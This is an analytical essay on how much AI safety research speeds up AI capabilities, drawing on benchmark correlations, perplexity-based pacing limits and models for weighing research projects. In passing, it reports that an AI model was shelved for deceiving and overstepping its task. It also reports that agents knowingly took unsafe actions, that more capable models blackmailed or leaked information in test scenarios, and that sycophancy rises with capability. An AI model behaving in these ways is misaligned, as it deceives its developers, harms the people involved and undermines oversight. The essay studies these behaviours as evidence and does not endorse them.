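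Interpretability can also make models slightly less capable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models designed from the start to use concepts that people can recognise. This design reduced performance slightly, and the loss stayed about the same as the researchers increased computing power a thousandfold. The larger models also used the concepts in ways closer to what people would expect. A developer might accept this loss in return for a model whose decisions people can inspect. But the researchers chose the concepts in advance, and most of the concepts describe a text's topic. Concepts like these could make it easier to tell when a model is drawing on chemistry than when it is lying.

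Interpretability researchers have meanwhile become more open about the field's commercial and scientific uses. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability can replace trial and error in model design with engineering based on how models compute. It also reports that grandmasters have learned new ideas from the internal workings of AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any person. But it describes the problem of showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, an important safety use, as largely unsolved. Soares predicted roughly this order, in which uses for capability arrive before the most important uses for alignment, though the capability gains so far are modest.

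### When a failed safety test delays a release

Poor alignment can hold up deployment, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But the model did badly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what its task allowed.

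A technique that fixed both faults would have allowed the planned release. So even deception that customers would not notice can matter commercially if a company looks for it and refuses to release a model that shows it. Jackson objects that no private company should make this decision, partly because the next company might decide differently.

In this case the possible gain was a matter of weeks, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI #195*). Customers also had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The gain would be larger if several models in a row failed the same test, or if a company had to wait for a scientific advance before it could release anything better.

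The Chinese company Moonshot took a much narrower measure with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model harder to misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

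This kind of filtering deliberately makes a model less capable, at least at the skill it targets, so its spillover is negative. But it defends against misuse, which is not an alignment failure. Filtering also works only where a danger depends on a particular body of knowledge, so removing a few documents would not stop a model from deceiving its developers.

### Breadth compared with spillover

In the table, "high" breadth means advocates expect the research to help with most alignment failures, and "low" means they expect it to help with one or a few. These ratings are rough judgements, and only the one for RLHF is based on a published comparison of techniques.

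| Research | Safety aim | Breadth | Effect on capabilities or release | Without the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Make models do what users intend | Low | Exam scores unchanged; much more useful models; days to weeks of acceleration through ChatGPT | Companies would probably have adopted it later |
| Step-by-step supervision | Reward sound reasoning | Medium | Better choice of mathematics answers; no clear role in DeepSeek-R1 | Developers would still have rewarded correct final answers |
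| Induction heads | Understand how models work | High | Helped in designing cheaper networks, mostly small ones | Researchers already had similar tests of recall |
| Rewards from internal features | Reduce invented facts | Low so far | Benchmark scores unchanged; much cheaper supervision | Developers would have used more expensive AI judges |
| Models built to be interpretable | Let people inspect decisions | High | Small, fixed loss of performance | Developers would have built ordinary models |
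| A fix for GPT-6.1 Astra (hypothetical) | Prevent deception and overreach | Medium | Release some weeks earlier | OpenAI released a successor in November |
| Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's data | Prevent misuse | None | Hacking score 9.5 points lower | The model would have been better at hacking |

Breadth does not predict spillover well in these cases. The largest effect came from RLHF, which is narrow, while one of the two broadest lines of work had a small positive effect and the other a small negative one. A better predictor seems to be whether a technique fixes a problem that customers notice and fits easily into how companies already train models. RLHF did both. This explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

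Seven cases are too few to show much. With seven items, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.79, on a scale from −1 to 1, before a standard test can distinguish it from chance. The cases are also far from a random sample. People argue about RLHF because it changed a famous product, and they write much less about safety techniques that had no visible effect on capabilities.

The high ratings also reflect what advocates expect from interpretability, since nobody has yet used it to prevent most alignment failures. Interpretability's spillover may be small because the research is immature. If Soares is right, capability gains will grow as researchers understand models better, and a table made in ten years could show the pattern missing from this one.

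## Measuring safety progress separately from capability

Seven hand-picked cases cannot settle how closely safety and capability are linked. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, provide far more data. If a safety benchmark measures something separate from capability, a model's score on it should not depend much on how capable the model is. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, tests dozens of benchmarks for this. The title refers to what a company can do when safety scores rise with capability: train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

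### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common-sense reasoning. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The researchers rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

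They then reduced each row to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, then

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in all 12 columns, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model had the lowest, −7.56. These scores only compare the models with one another.

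The last step was to compare the capabilities scores with each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Ren and colleagues call the result the benchmark's capabilities correlation. It is 100% if both rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. If two rankings of five models are identical except that two neighbours are swapped, it is 90%. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

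As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark in that range tracks general capability about as closely as another capability benchmark would. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

### What models know and what they do

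Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow capability closely. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
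| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| RuLES Red Team | It keeps to rules when a user tries to trick it | 16.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | It refuses harmful requests in disguise | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (three subjects) | It lacks knowledge useful for building weapons or hacking | −81.1% to −87.5% |

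The benchmarks at the top mostly test what a model knows, while sycophancy is a tendency in how it behaves. More capable chat models knew more about ethics and also agreed with users more. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, and warn against relying on it without measurements. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a later review of 40 benchmarks, supports the distinction with several benchmarks in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

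The results were hard to predict by intuition. ETHICS, which the study's senior author, Hendrycks, had helped to create, was one of the benchmarks most closely correlated with capability. For adversarial robustness, the results depended on the type of test. Scores on older tests, in which people or programs alter a text to confuse a model, mostly rose with capability, with correlations of up to 81.5%. Scores on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, did not. BBQ, a bias benchmark, had a correlation with capability of −37.3% on the ambiguous half of its questions and 76.8% on the half with enough information to answer them. Google DeepMind has nevertheless reported scores from the second half as a safety measure.

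Some of the figures are less informative than they look. The result for weapons knowledge follows from the scoring, since a model loses points for correctly answering questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are too weak for a standard test to distinguish from chance, which with 26 models requires a rank correlation of about 39% in either direction. Eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, so they are not really independent examples.

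GPQA is in the table because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight. But its score measures how well a model answers hard questions on its own, whereas an oversight experiment tests whether a less knowledgeable person can get correct answers from the model. The high correlation is good evidence that GPQA scores are a poor measure of progress in oversight, but much weaker evidence that oversight techniques themselves only add capability.

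### Two measures of the same property

How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. Ren and colleagues tested two formulas on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right at that level of confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The correlations were similar for image-recognition models, at 98.5% and 15.2% respectively.

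The reason is that the Brier score contains two things. Let c be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and a(c) the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. For the chosen answer, the score is

E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

where E means the average over all answers. The first term is the squared calibration error, and the RMS measure is its square root. The second, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as a model becomes more accurate.

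Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its RMS calibration error is 0, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always states 80% confidence. Its RMS calibration error is 15 percentage points, and its Brier score is 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. Lower is better on both measures, so the second model has the better Brier score even though it is worse calibrated. A company could therefore improve its Brier score just by training a more accurate model.

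Truthfulness has a similar problem. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the share of truthful answers had a capabilities correlation of 32.8%. An answer like "I have no comment" is truthful but tells the user nothing, so a second score also considers whether answers are informative. That score had a capabilities correlation of 72.9%.

### What the correlations say about breadth

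Among these benchmarks, how closely a score follows capability seems to depend on whether the test rewards knowledge and skill. The results appear to support the argument from breadth, because satisfying human preferences is about as general as a safety goal can be and follows capability closely, while resisting jailbreaks is a narrower goal and does not. But MT-Bench is general in the sense that it covers many tasks, and a good score on its 80 conversations is weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its developers or collude with a copy of itself. ETHICS also has a narrower subject than MT-Bench but a slightly higher correlation with capability.

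A benchmark's correlation with capability across models can also differ from a research project's effect on capability. If a method raised every model's TruthfulQA score by five points and changed nothing else, the models would stay in the same order and the benchmark's correlation would still be 81.2%, even though the method made no model more capable. Conversely, a method might make a model better at recognizing jailbreaks by making it better at reasoning, even though jailbreak resistance correlates negatively with capability across models.

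Ren and colleagues instead take a high correlation to mean that ordinary progress will probably improve the property anyway. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted effort, but it assumes that the property will improve in time. If it improves only as models become more dangerous, it may always lag behind what safety requires.

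Their study does not directly cover interpretability, the main example of broad safety research. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. They also do not claim that a low correlation with capability makes a benchmark good. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero.

### Later studies

All the chat models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Later studies have tested newer models, but mostly on narrower questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

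One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model records of AI agents' actions and asks it to label each record safe or unsafe. Its official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its unsafe labels that are correct. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but specificity, the share of safe records the model labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. As with calibration, scoring the same answers with a different formula changed the conclusion.

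F1 also had a more basic fault, which is that a program could outscore some models by labeling every record unsafe. Such a program scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives 0.69. Five of the 21 models that produced usable answers scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its scores have little connection with scientific knowledge, as measured by GPQA. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.12, calculated from the scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models. But an agent that tries to do harm and fails also scores as safe, so incompetence may hide some of the differences in willingness to do harm. The model that scores as safest, Llama-3.1-8B, has the second-lowest GPQA score.

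In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models that scored higher on MMLU and GPQA were more likely to blackmail or leak information. The correlation between these scores and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models. Like the sycophancy result, this suggests that some alignment failures become more common as models become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

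Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off in which models that recognised harmless records well were more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, it disappeared (+0.02). When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU similarly fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

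*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that benchmarks meant to measure the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but those meant to measure the same safety property, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often disagreed, with correlations close to zero or negative. The disagreement may arise because a word like "bias" covers several separate things, so it need not mean that the benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a single safety score built in the same way as the capabilities score is hard to justify, and a claim that a method "improves safety" has to name the property and the test.

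### Testing a method on a fixed model

A better way to measure a safety method's effect is to apply the method to one model and record both safety and capability before and after. The model's size and original training data stay the same, so they cannot explain the change. Using this approach, OpenAI found that RLHF had left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, and Prasad and colleagues found that their method reduced invented facts without lowering Gemma's benchmark scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika can use the same measurements to tell whether a method has lifted a model above the trend line.

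A careful experiment would include a control. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 10,000 examples of honest answers. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on ordinary answers, since any extra training can change a model. The researcher then gives both copies and the original the same safety and capability tests. The effect of the honesty data is the difference between the two trained copies' scores. The researcher repeats the experiment on models of several sizes.

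The capability tests have to include the kind of work people use the model for, because exam scores alone would not have shown most of what RLHF changed. Of the 40 safety benchmarks in the review of agent benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so a researcher using one of those has to measure capability separately.

Small changes are also hard to detect. If a method randomly changes 50 of a model's answers on a 500-question exam, and each change is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the score will typically move by about 1.4 percentage points. A one-point change on such a test therefore neither indicates spillover nor rules out a small amount of it.

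Holding the model fixed solves some problems with the benchmarks themselves. The Brier score is misleading for comparing different models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes checking a benchmark the same way. If conditioning a model to show a personality trait changes its safety score but not its MMLU score, the safety benchmark probably measures more than competence.

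Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep holding the model fixed without enforcement. Early researchers on image corruption (blur, noise and similar damage) used robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers want to raise it by any means, including training a better model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, such as RMS calibration error. A funder or journal could still require before-and-after results for each new method.

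Even a well-run test would miss some spillover. A discovery about how a model works doesn't change the model, so the test would show no effect on safety or capability. The induction-head research, for example, affected capabilities later, when other people used it to design new networks. The test would also miss faster deployment, because releasing a model sooner doesn't change its scores.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

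Any of these methods also needs a good measure of capability, and in late 2026 the leading AI companies were arguing about what it should be. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for all developers. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To calculate a model's perplexity, developers test it on text that it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, and there are N of them, then

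perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and measure it before training the model on human feedback or reasoning tasks.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,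 reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as assistants.

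Loss can miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The index belongs to the same family as one from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, much as the first principal component does. Loss can also put models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with about 0.90) but scored only 137, according to a Chinese article on Kaplan's reply (极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

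Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the concern about methods that companies discover but hold back, because a company that stole them or broke the agreement could advance very quickly. They still think a limit would do more good than harm, since it would slow development for a time and others could improve the standard later.

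Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per piece. If two models both have a total loss of 120 on a passage, one that splits it into 120 pieces has a loss of 1.0 per piece, and one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

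Perplexity would be a poor measure of how much some alignment research improves capability. A company measures it before RLHF begins, so it would miss any effect of RLHF, the safety technique with the largest known effect on AI products. Perplexity works better for changes to the network itself, such as the H3 design.

Perplexity also mixes accuracy with calibration, as the Brier score does. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate. For example, a model that answers eight of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, with 80% confidence each time, has a perplexity of about 1.65 on the answers. If another model answers nine correctly with 99.9% confidence each time, its one very confident mistake raises its perplexity to about 2.0. If a safety researcher made the second model less overconfident without changing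 any of its answers, its perplexity would fall, and the better calibration would look like a gain in capability.

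## Estimating the ratio and deciding how high it must be

Tests can measure how much a method changes a model's safety and capability scores, but someone choosing a project still has to decide how much capability gain is too much. Hendrycks would aim for none. Others have tried to calculate a threshold, and the simplest way compares a project with the average of all AI research.

### Beating the average

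The researcher Ryan Carey proposed this comparison. Let s be the total safety work done before advanced AI arrives, and c the total capabilities work. Carey assumes that things go well if s > c/k, where the constant k is smaller if safety turns out to be harder. In other words, the ratio s/c has to exceed 1/k.

A project that adds sᵢ to safety and cᵢ to capabilities helps if it raises the overall ratio:

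(s + sᵢ)/(c + cᵢ) > s/c

Multiplying both sides by c(c + cᵢ) and cancelling the common term leaves csᵢ > scᵢ, which is the same as

sᵢ/cᵢ > s/c

A project raises the overall ratio of safety to capabilities work, s/c, if its own ratio is higher. If 3% of all AI work goes to safety, s/c is 3/97, or about 0.03. A project that contributes equally to safety and capabilities has a ratio of 1, more than 30 times that threshold. Even a project whose contribution is 90% capabilities would exceed it, with a ratio of 0.11. Carey concludes that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about spillover and a bit more about how much the work adds to safety.

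Carey also claims that the chance of success rises linearly with s/c, but this doesn't follow from his assumptions. He suggests log-uniform beliefs about how much work is necessary, which means that the true figure is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. If the required ratio is log-uniform between a and b, then

P(success) = ln((s/c)/a) / ln(b/a)

The chance of success grows with the logarithm of s/c. If the required ratio lies between 0.01 and 1, raising s/c from 0.03 to 0.04 adds 6.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.31 adds only 0.7. The chance would grow linearly if the required ratio were equally likely to fall in any interval of the same width.

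The threshold survives this correction, because the chance of success still rises whenever s/c does. The logarithm also gives a handy way to compare projects of different sizes. A small project changes ln(s/c) by about

sᵢ/s − cᵢ/c

which is the fraction it adds to all safety work minus the fraction it adds to all capabilities work. If the world does 3 units of safety work and 97 of capabilities work, 0.01 units of pure safety work change ln(s/c) by 0.0033. A project three times as large that splits its effort equally changes it by 0.0048. On these assumptions, the larger project does more good despite its spillover.

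### How much safety the world still needs

One commenter objected that s and c must be the final totals in situations where one more project could change the outcome. Perhaps the world narrowly succeeds only if it turns sharply towards safety near the end. If a quarter of all work in those situations goes to safety, the threshold is 25/75, or 0.33. The evenly split project still passes, but the one that is 90% capabilities work now fails.

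Another commenter pointed out that a project can do less harm than average and still do harm, and that 100 capabilities researchers might build something lethal before 10,000 safety researchers find out how to prevent it. In Carey's terms, the required ratio could be above 100. His rule compares a project with what everyone else is doing, so its answer doesn't depend on how much safety the world needs.

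*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) bases the required ratio on how much research is still needed. F is the research still necessary for a friendly AI, one whose values people would favour, and G is the research still necessary for any AGI, friendly or not. A project has to produce at least F/G units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research it leaks. In one example, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so the threshold is 10. A simulation of a rat's brain with a ratio of 6 fails, and a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 passes. According to a comment on *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Critch has described a similar picture in conversation, with one fuel tank for capabilities and another for alignment. Most research adds some fuel to both, and people lose if the capabilities tank fills first.

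The two rules can give different results for the same project. Suppose that F is 2,000 and G is 200, and that other people produce 100 units of safety research and 20 of capabilities research a year. They will finish the capabilities research in 10 years and the safety research in 20. A project that adds 28 units of safety and 4 of capabilities has a ratio of 7, so it fails Gooen and Shovelain's test. But it saves 0.28 years of safety research and only 0.2 years of capabilities research, so it narrows the ten-year gap, as Carey's rule predicts, though only by 0.08 years.

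Now suppose that other people produce 200 units of safety research a year. Both kinds of research would finish in ten years, so a small project could decide which finishes first. The same project shortens safety research by 0.14 years and capabilities research by 0.2 years, so it does harm. It now fails both rules, because other people's ratio is 200/20, the same as F/G. The rules therefore agree when the race is close, which is when the decision matters most. Someone who expects safety to be very hard should use the demanding threshold, since only a world that does a lot of safety research could come close to succeeding.

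Gooen and Shovelain also ask how much an organisation would have to do if it wanted to guarantee a good outcome by itself. It has to finish the safety research before the world finishes the capabilities research. With constant rates of work, it needs a yearly output of safety research greater than

(F/G) × (others' capabilities output + its own leaks) − others' safety output

In the example with a ten-year gap, this comes to 10 × 20 − 100, or 100 units a year, even if the organisation leaks nothing. If it leaks 5 units a year, it needs 150.

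Gooen assumed that the outcome is settled when someone can first build AGI. He called this assumption the most controversial and hoped it was false. If people have years to study and correct early systems, safety research continues after G runs out and the threshold is too strict. A commenter suggested that safety researchers might find a design that becomes safe once it contains a sufficiently capable learning system. Capabilities research would then be part of the safety plan, and it might be best to do it in secret.

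*My simple model for alignment vs capability* offers a more permissive version. It counts "paths", which are findings that led to further research or were applied to a real system. If capabilities research has so far produced ten paths for every alignment path, a project that produces nine capabilities paths for each alignment path is still an improvement. The author had never seen an alignment proposal that seemed likely to have a worse ratio than ten to one, and so thought alignment research was almost always worth the risk. But this method gives a 1% saving in training time the same weight as the invention of the Transformer. The author admits this weakness and suggests counting important paths several times, though a breakthrough could be worth thousands of ordinary findings.

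### Research that extra people cannot shorten

Soares rejects the whole idea of accepting one unit of capabilities progress for every two of alignment progress, because he thinks alignment depends on serial research, whose steps must follow one another. In his simplified model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

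If advanced AI is 26 years away, four researchers who start now will finish the serial pieces with a year to spare. A project that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought advanced AI forward by two years would supply 90% of the necessary alignment research while using up 8% of the remaining time, which is an excellent ratio. But the effort would still fail, because the four researchers would have only 24 years, a year less than they need to finish the serial pieces.

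Soares expects the serial part to be theoretical. He thinks technical fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts, sees how to replace them. A field that needs three such rounds will struggle to fit them into five years, even with thousands of people. Studying how current models behave is easier to divide among many researchers. Soares therefore views agent foundations more favorably than most alignment research, even though it might also have some spillover. He believes it advances the serial part, and that mainstream researchers would be slower to use anything that leaked.

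The two lost years guarantee failure in this model because it fixes the arrival of advanced AI at 26 years away. If advanced AI were 40 years away, researchers would still finish in time, and if it were 20 years away, they would fail with or without the project. The loss matters only if the date is between 25 and 27 years away. If every date between 10 and 50 years from now is equally likely, the chance of that is 2/40, or 5%. Each lost year then lowers the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, assuming that people finish the parallel work in time. Serial research makes lost time harmful, but when the date is uncertain, each lost day lowers the chance of success by a finite amount that people can weigh against a project's benefits.

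One of Soares's readers objected that capabilities research may have serial steps too, in which case a safety project that speeds up only the parallel part may not bring advanced AI any closer. This objection is weak if building advanced AI takes little more than larger networks and more data, since few serial steps would then remain. Another reader pointed out that parts of interpretability are serial, such as working out how to interpret a Transformer at all, and that researchers may need fairly capable models to make progress on them.

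It may also be hard to tell in advance which research is serial. One reader noted that all of Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineers have often sped up enormously in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that engineers can divide up a problem once they know what they are trying to build, and that nobody yet knows this for alignment. People who have thought about the question for years disagree. One answer to the online question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cited an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who thinks it is less parallelizable. Another cited an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the idea.

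AI systems that do research could weaken Soares's argument more than any of these objections does. A serial step takes 25 years because of how fast people think, so a system that worked 30 times as fast would finish it in ten months. But the system would have to be good at inventing concepts, and people would have to be able to trust it before more dangerous systems arrived.

### From a ratio to a number of days

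A ratio is also a poor way to choose between projects that pass the threshold. A project with one unit of safety gain and no spillover has an infinite ratio, but Christiano would prefer one with ten units of safety gain and one of spillover. In his exchange with Hendrycks, he suggested subtracting instead: take the safety progress, and deduct the acceleration multiplied by some rate of exchange. That rate is the value of time. If a year of extra preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by v percentage points, a project that brings advanced AI forward by d days has to cut the risk by more than

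v × d / 365

percentage points. The hard part is estimating d.

An estimate should start with a mechanism, a specific way someone would use the result to build or sell a stronger system. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* recommends asking "Would other people like to use this too?" and how they would use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. A result could improve a model directly, suggest an idea to someone designing a new one, or help developers find mistakes faster. If nobody can describe a plausible mechanism after trying for a while, the ordinary spillover is probably small.

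The next factor is the number of people who could use the result. The same essay estimates that there are about 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers, but argues that the relevant group is much smaller. It therefore disputes a common reply to worries about spillover, that one project makes little difference among so many AI workers. A major machine-learning conference in 2022 had about 50 papers on robustness, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that subfield's output there. Most of those papers concerned present-day applications. The essay guesses that only about ten people's worth of work was relevant to the robustness of far more advanced AI, which is also what alignment researchers choose to study.

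A tenth of a subfield is still a small part of AI progress, because the subfield may contribute little. If all the research on that kind of robustness accounted for 1% of a year's progress, a tenth of it would be worth about nine hours. Counting users can also understate a result's effect. Most AI workers will ignore an obscure theoretical result, but the few people trying to invent the next approach to AI will look for the idea they are missing.

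Faster research and faster deployment need separate estimates. A before-and-after test on a fixed model can help estimate the effect on research, at least for direct gains in capability. The estimate for deployment depends on whether the result would let a company release something sooner, and how much sooner the extra revenue and investment would bring advanced AI.

The estimate should also leave out progress that other people would have made anyway. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* (a proposal from 2019) reports a common view among safety researchers that they need not worry about advancing capabilities, because somebody else would probably do the same work within six months. Its author mostly agrees, but still considers the effects and has avoided some ambitious projects because of them. If others would do the same work six months later, only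 those six months of earlier use count as spillover. The safety gain should be reduced in the same way.

Finally, there is a small chance of a large insight. Carey thinks worry is reasonable in a few situations. Technical researchers might become absorbed in a dangerous scheme outside current methods, such as AI that improves itself. People who forecast AI progress might discover what drives it and set off a rush. Someone concerned about safety might start a huge government AI project. Soares adds that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to bring advanced AI closer, but could bring it much closer, because nobody else is about to have the same idea.

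### A worked example

Suppose five researchers spend a year building a tool that traces a model's wrong answers to the training examples that caused them. They want to find out where deception comes from. Developers could also use the tool to find bad training data, so the work could spill over into capabilities. The figures that follow are invented.

The developers who adopt the tool account for 20% of progress towards advanced AI. They spend a tenth of their research effort looking for bad data, and the tool makes that work 1% faster. The tool therefore speeds up overall progress by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.02%, which is about 0.07 days for each year of use. Somebody else would have built a similar tool a year later, so only one year of this speedup counts.

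The tool also helps one company fix a fault and release a product 15 days sooner. If the extra revenue and investment from each day of earlier release bring advanced AI forward by 0.0025 days, this adds about 0.04 days. Ordinary spillover comes to 0.11 days.

The researchers also estimate a 1% chance that they will stumble on an insight that would bring advanced AI forward by 30 days, which is an expected loss of 0.30 days. This brings the total to 0.41 days, or about ten hours. If a year of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the project has to cut it by more than 2 × 0.41/365, or about 0.002 percentage points (roughly one chance in 45,000), to make up for the lost time.

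This is a low bar, but one project's effect on the risk is also tiny. If 2,000 similar projects would together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the average project cuts it by 0.005 points and passes comfortably, but a project a third as useful would fail.

The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Expected acceleration (days) | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) |
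|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| No chance of a large insight | 0.11 | 0.0006 |
| Ordinary spillover ten times as large | 1.40 | 0.008 |
| The insight is worth 180 days | 1.91 | 0.010 |
| A year of preparation cuts risk by 10 points | 0.41 | 0.011 |
| The chance of the insight is 10% | 3.11 | 0.017 |
| A 10% chance of a 180-day insight, and a year cuts risk by 10 points | 18.11 | 0.50 |

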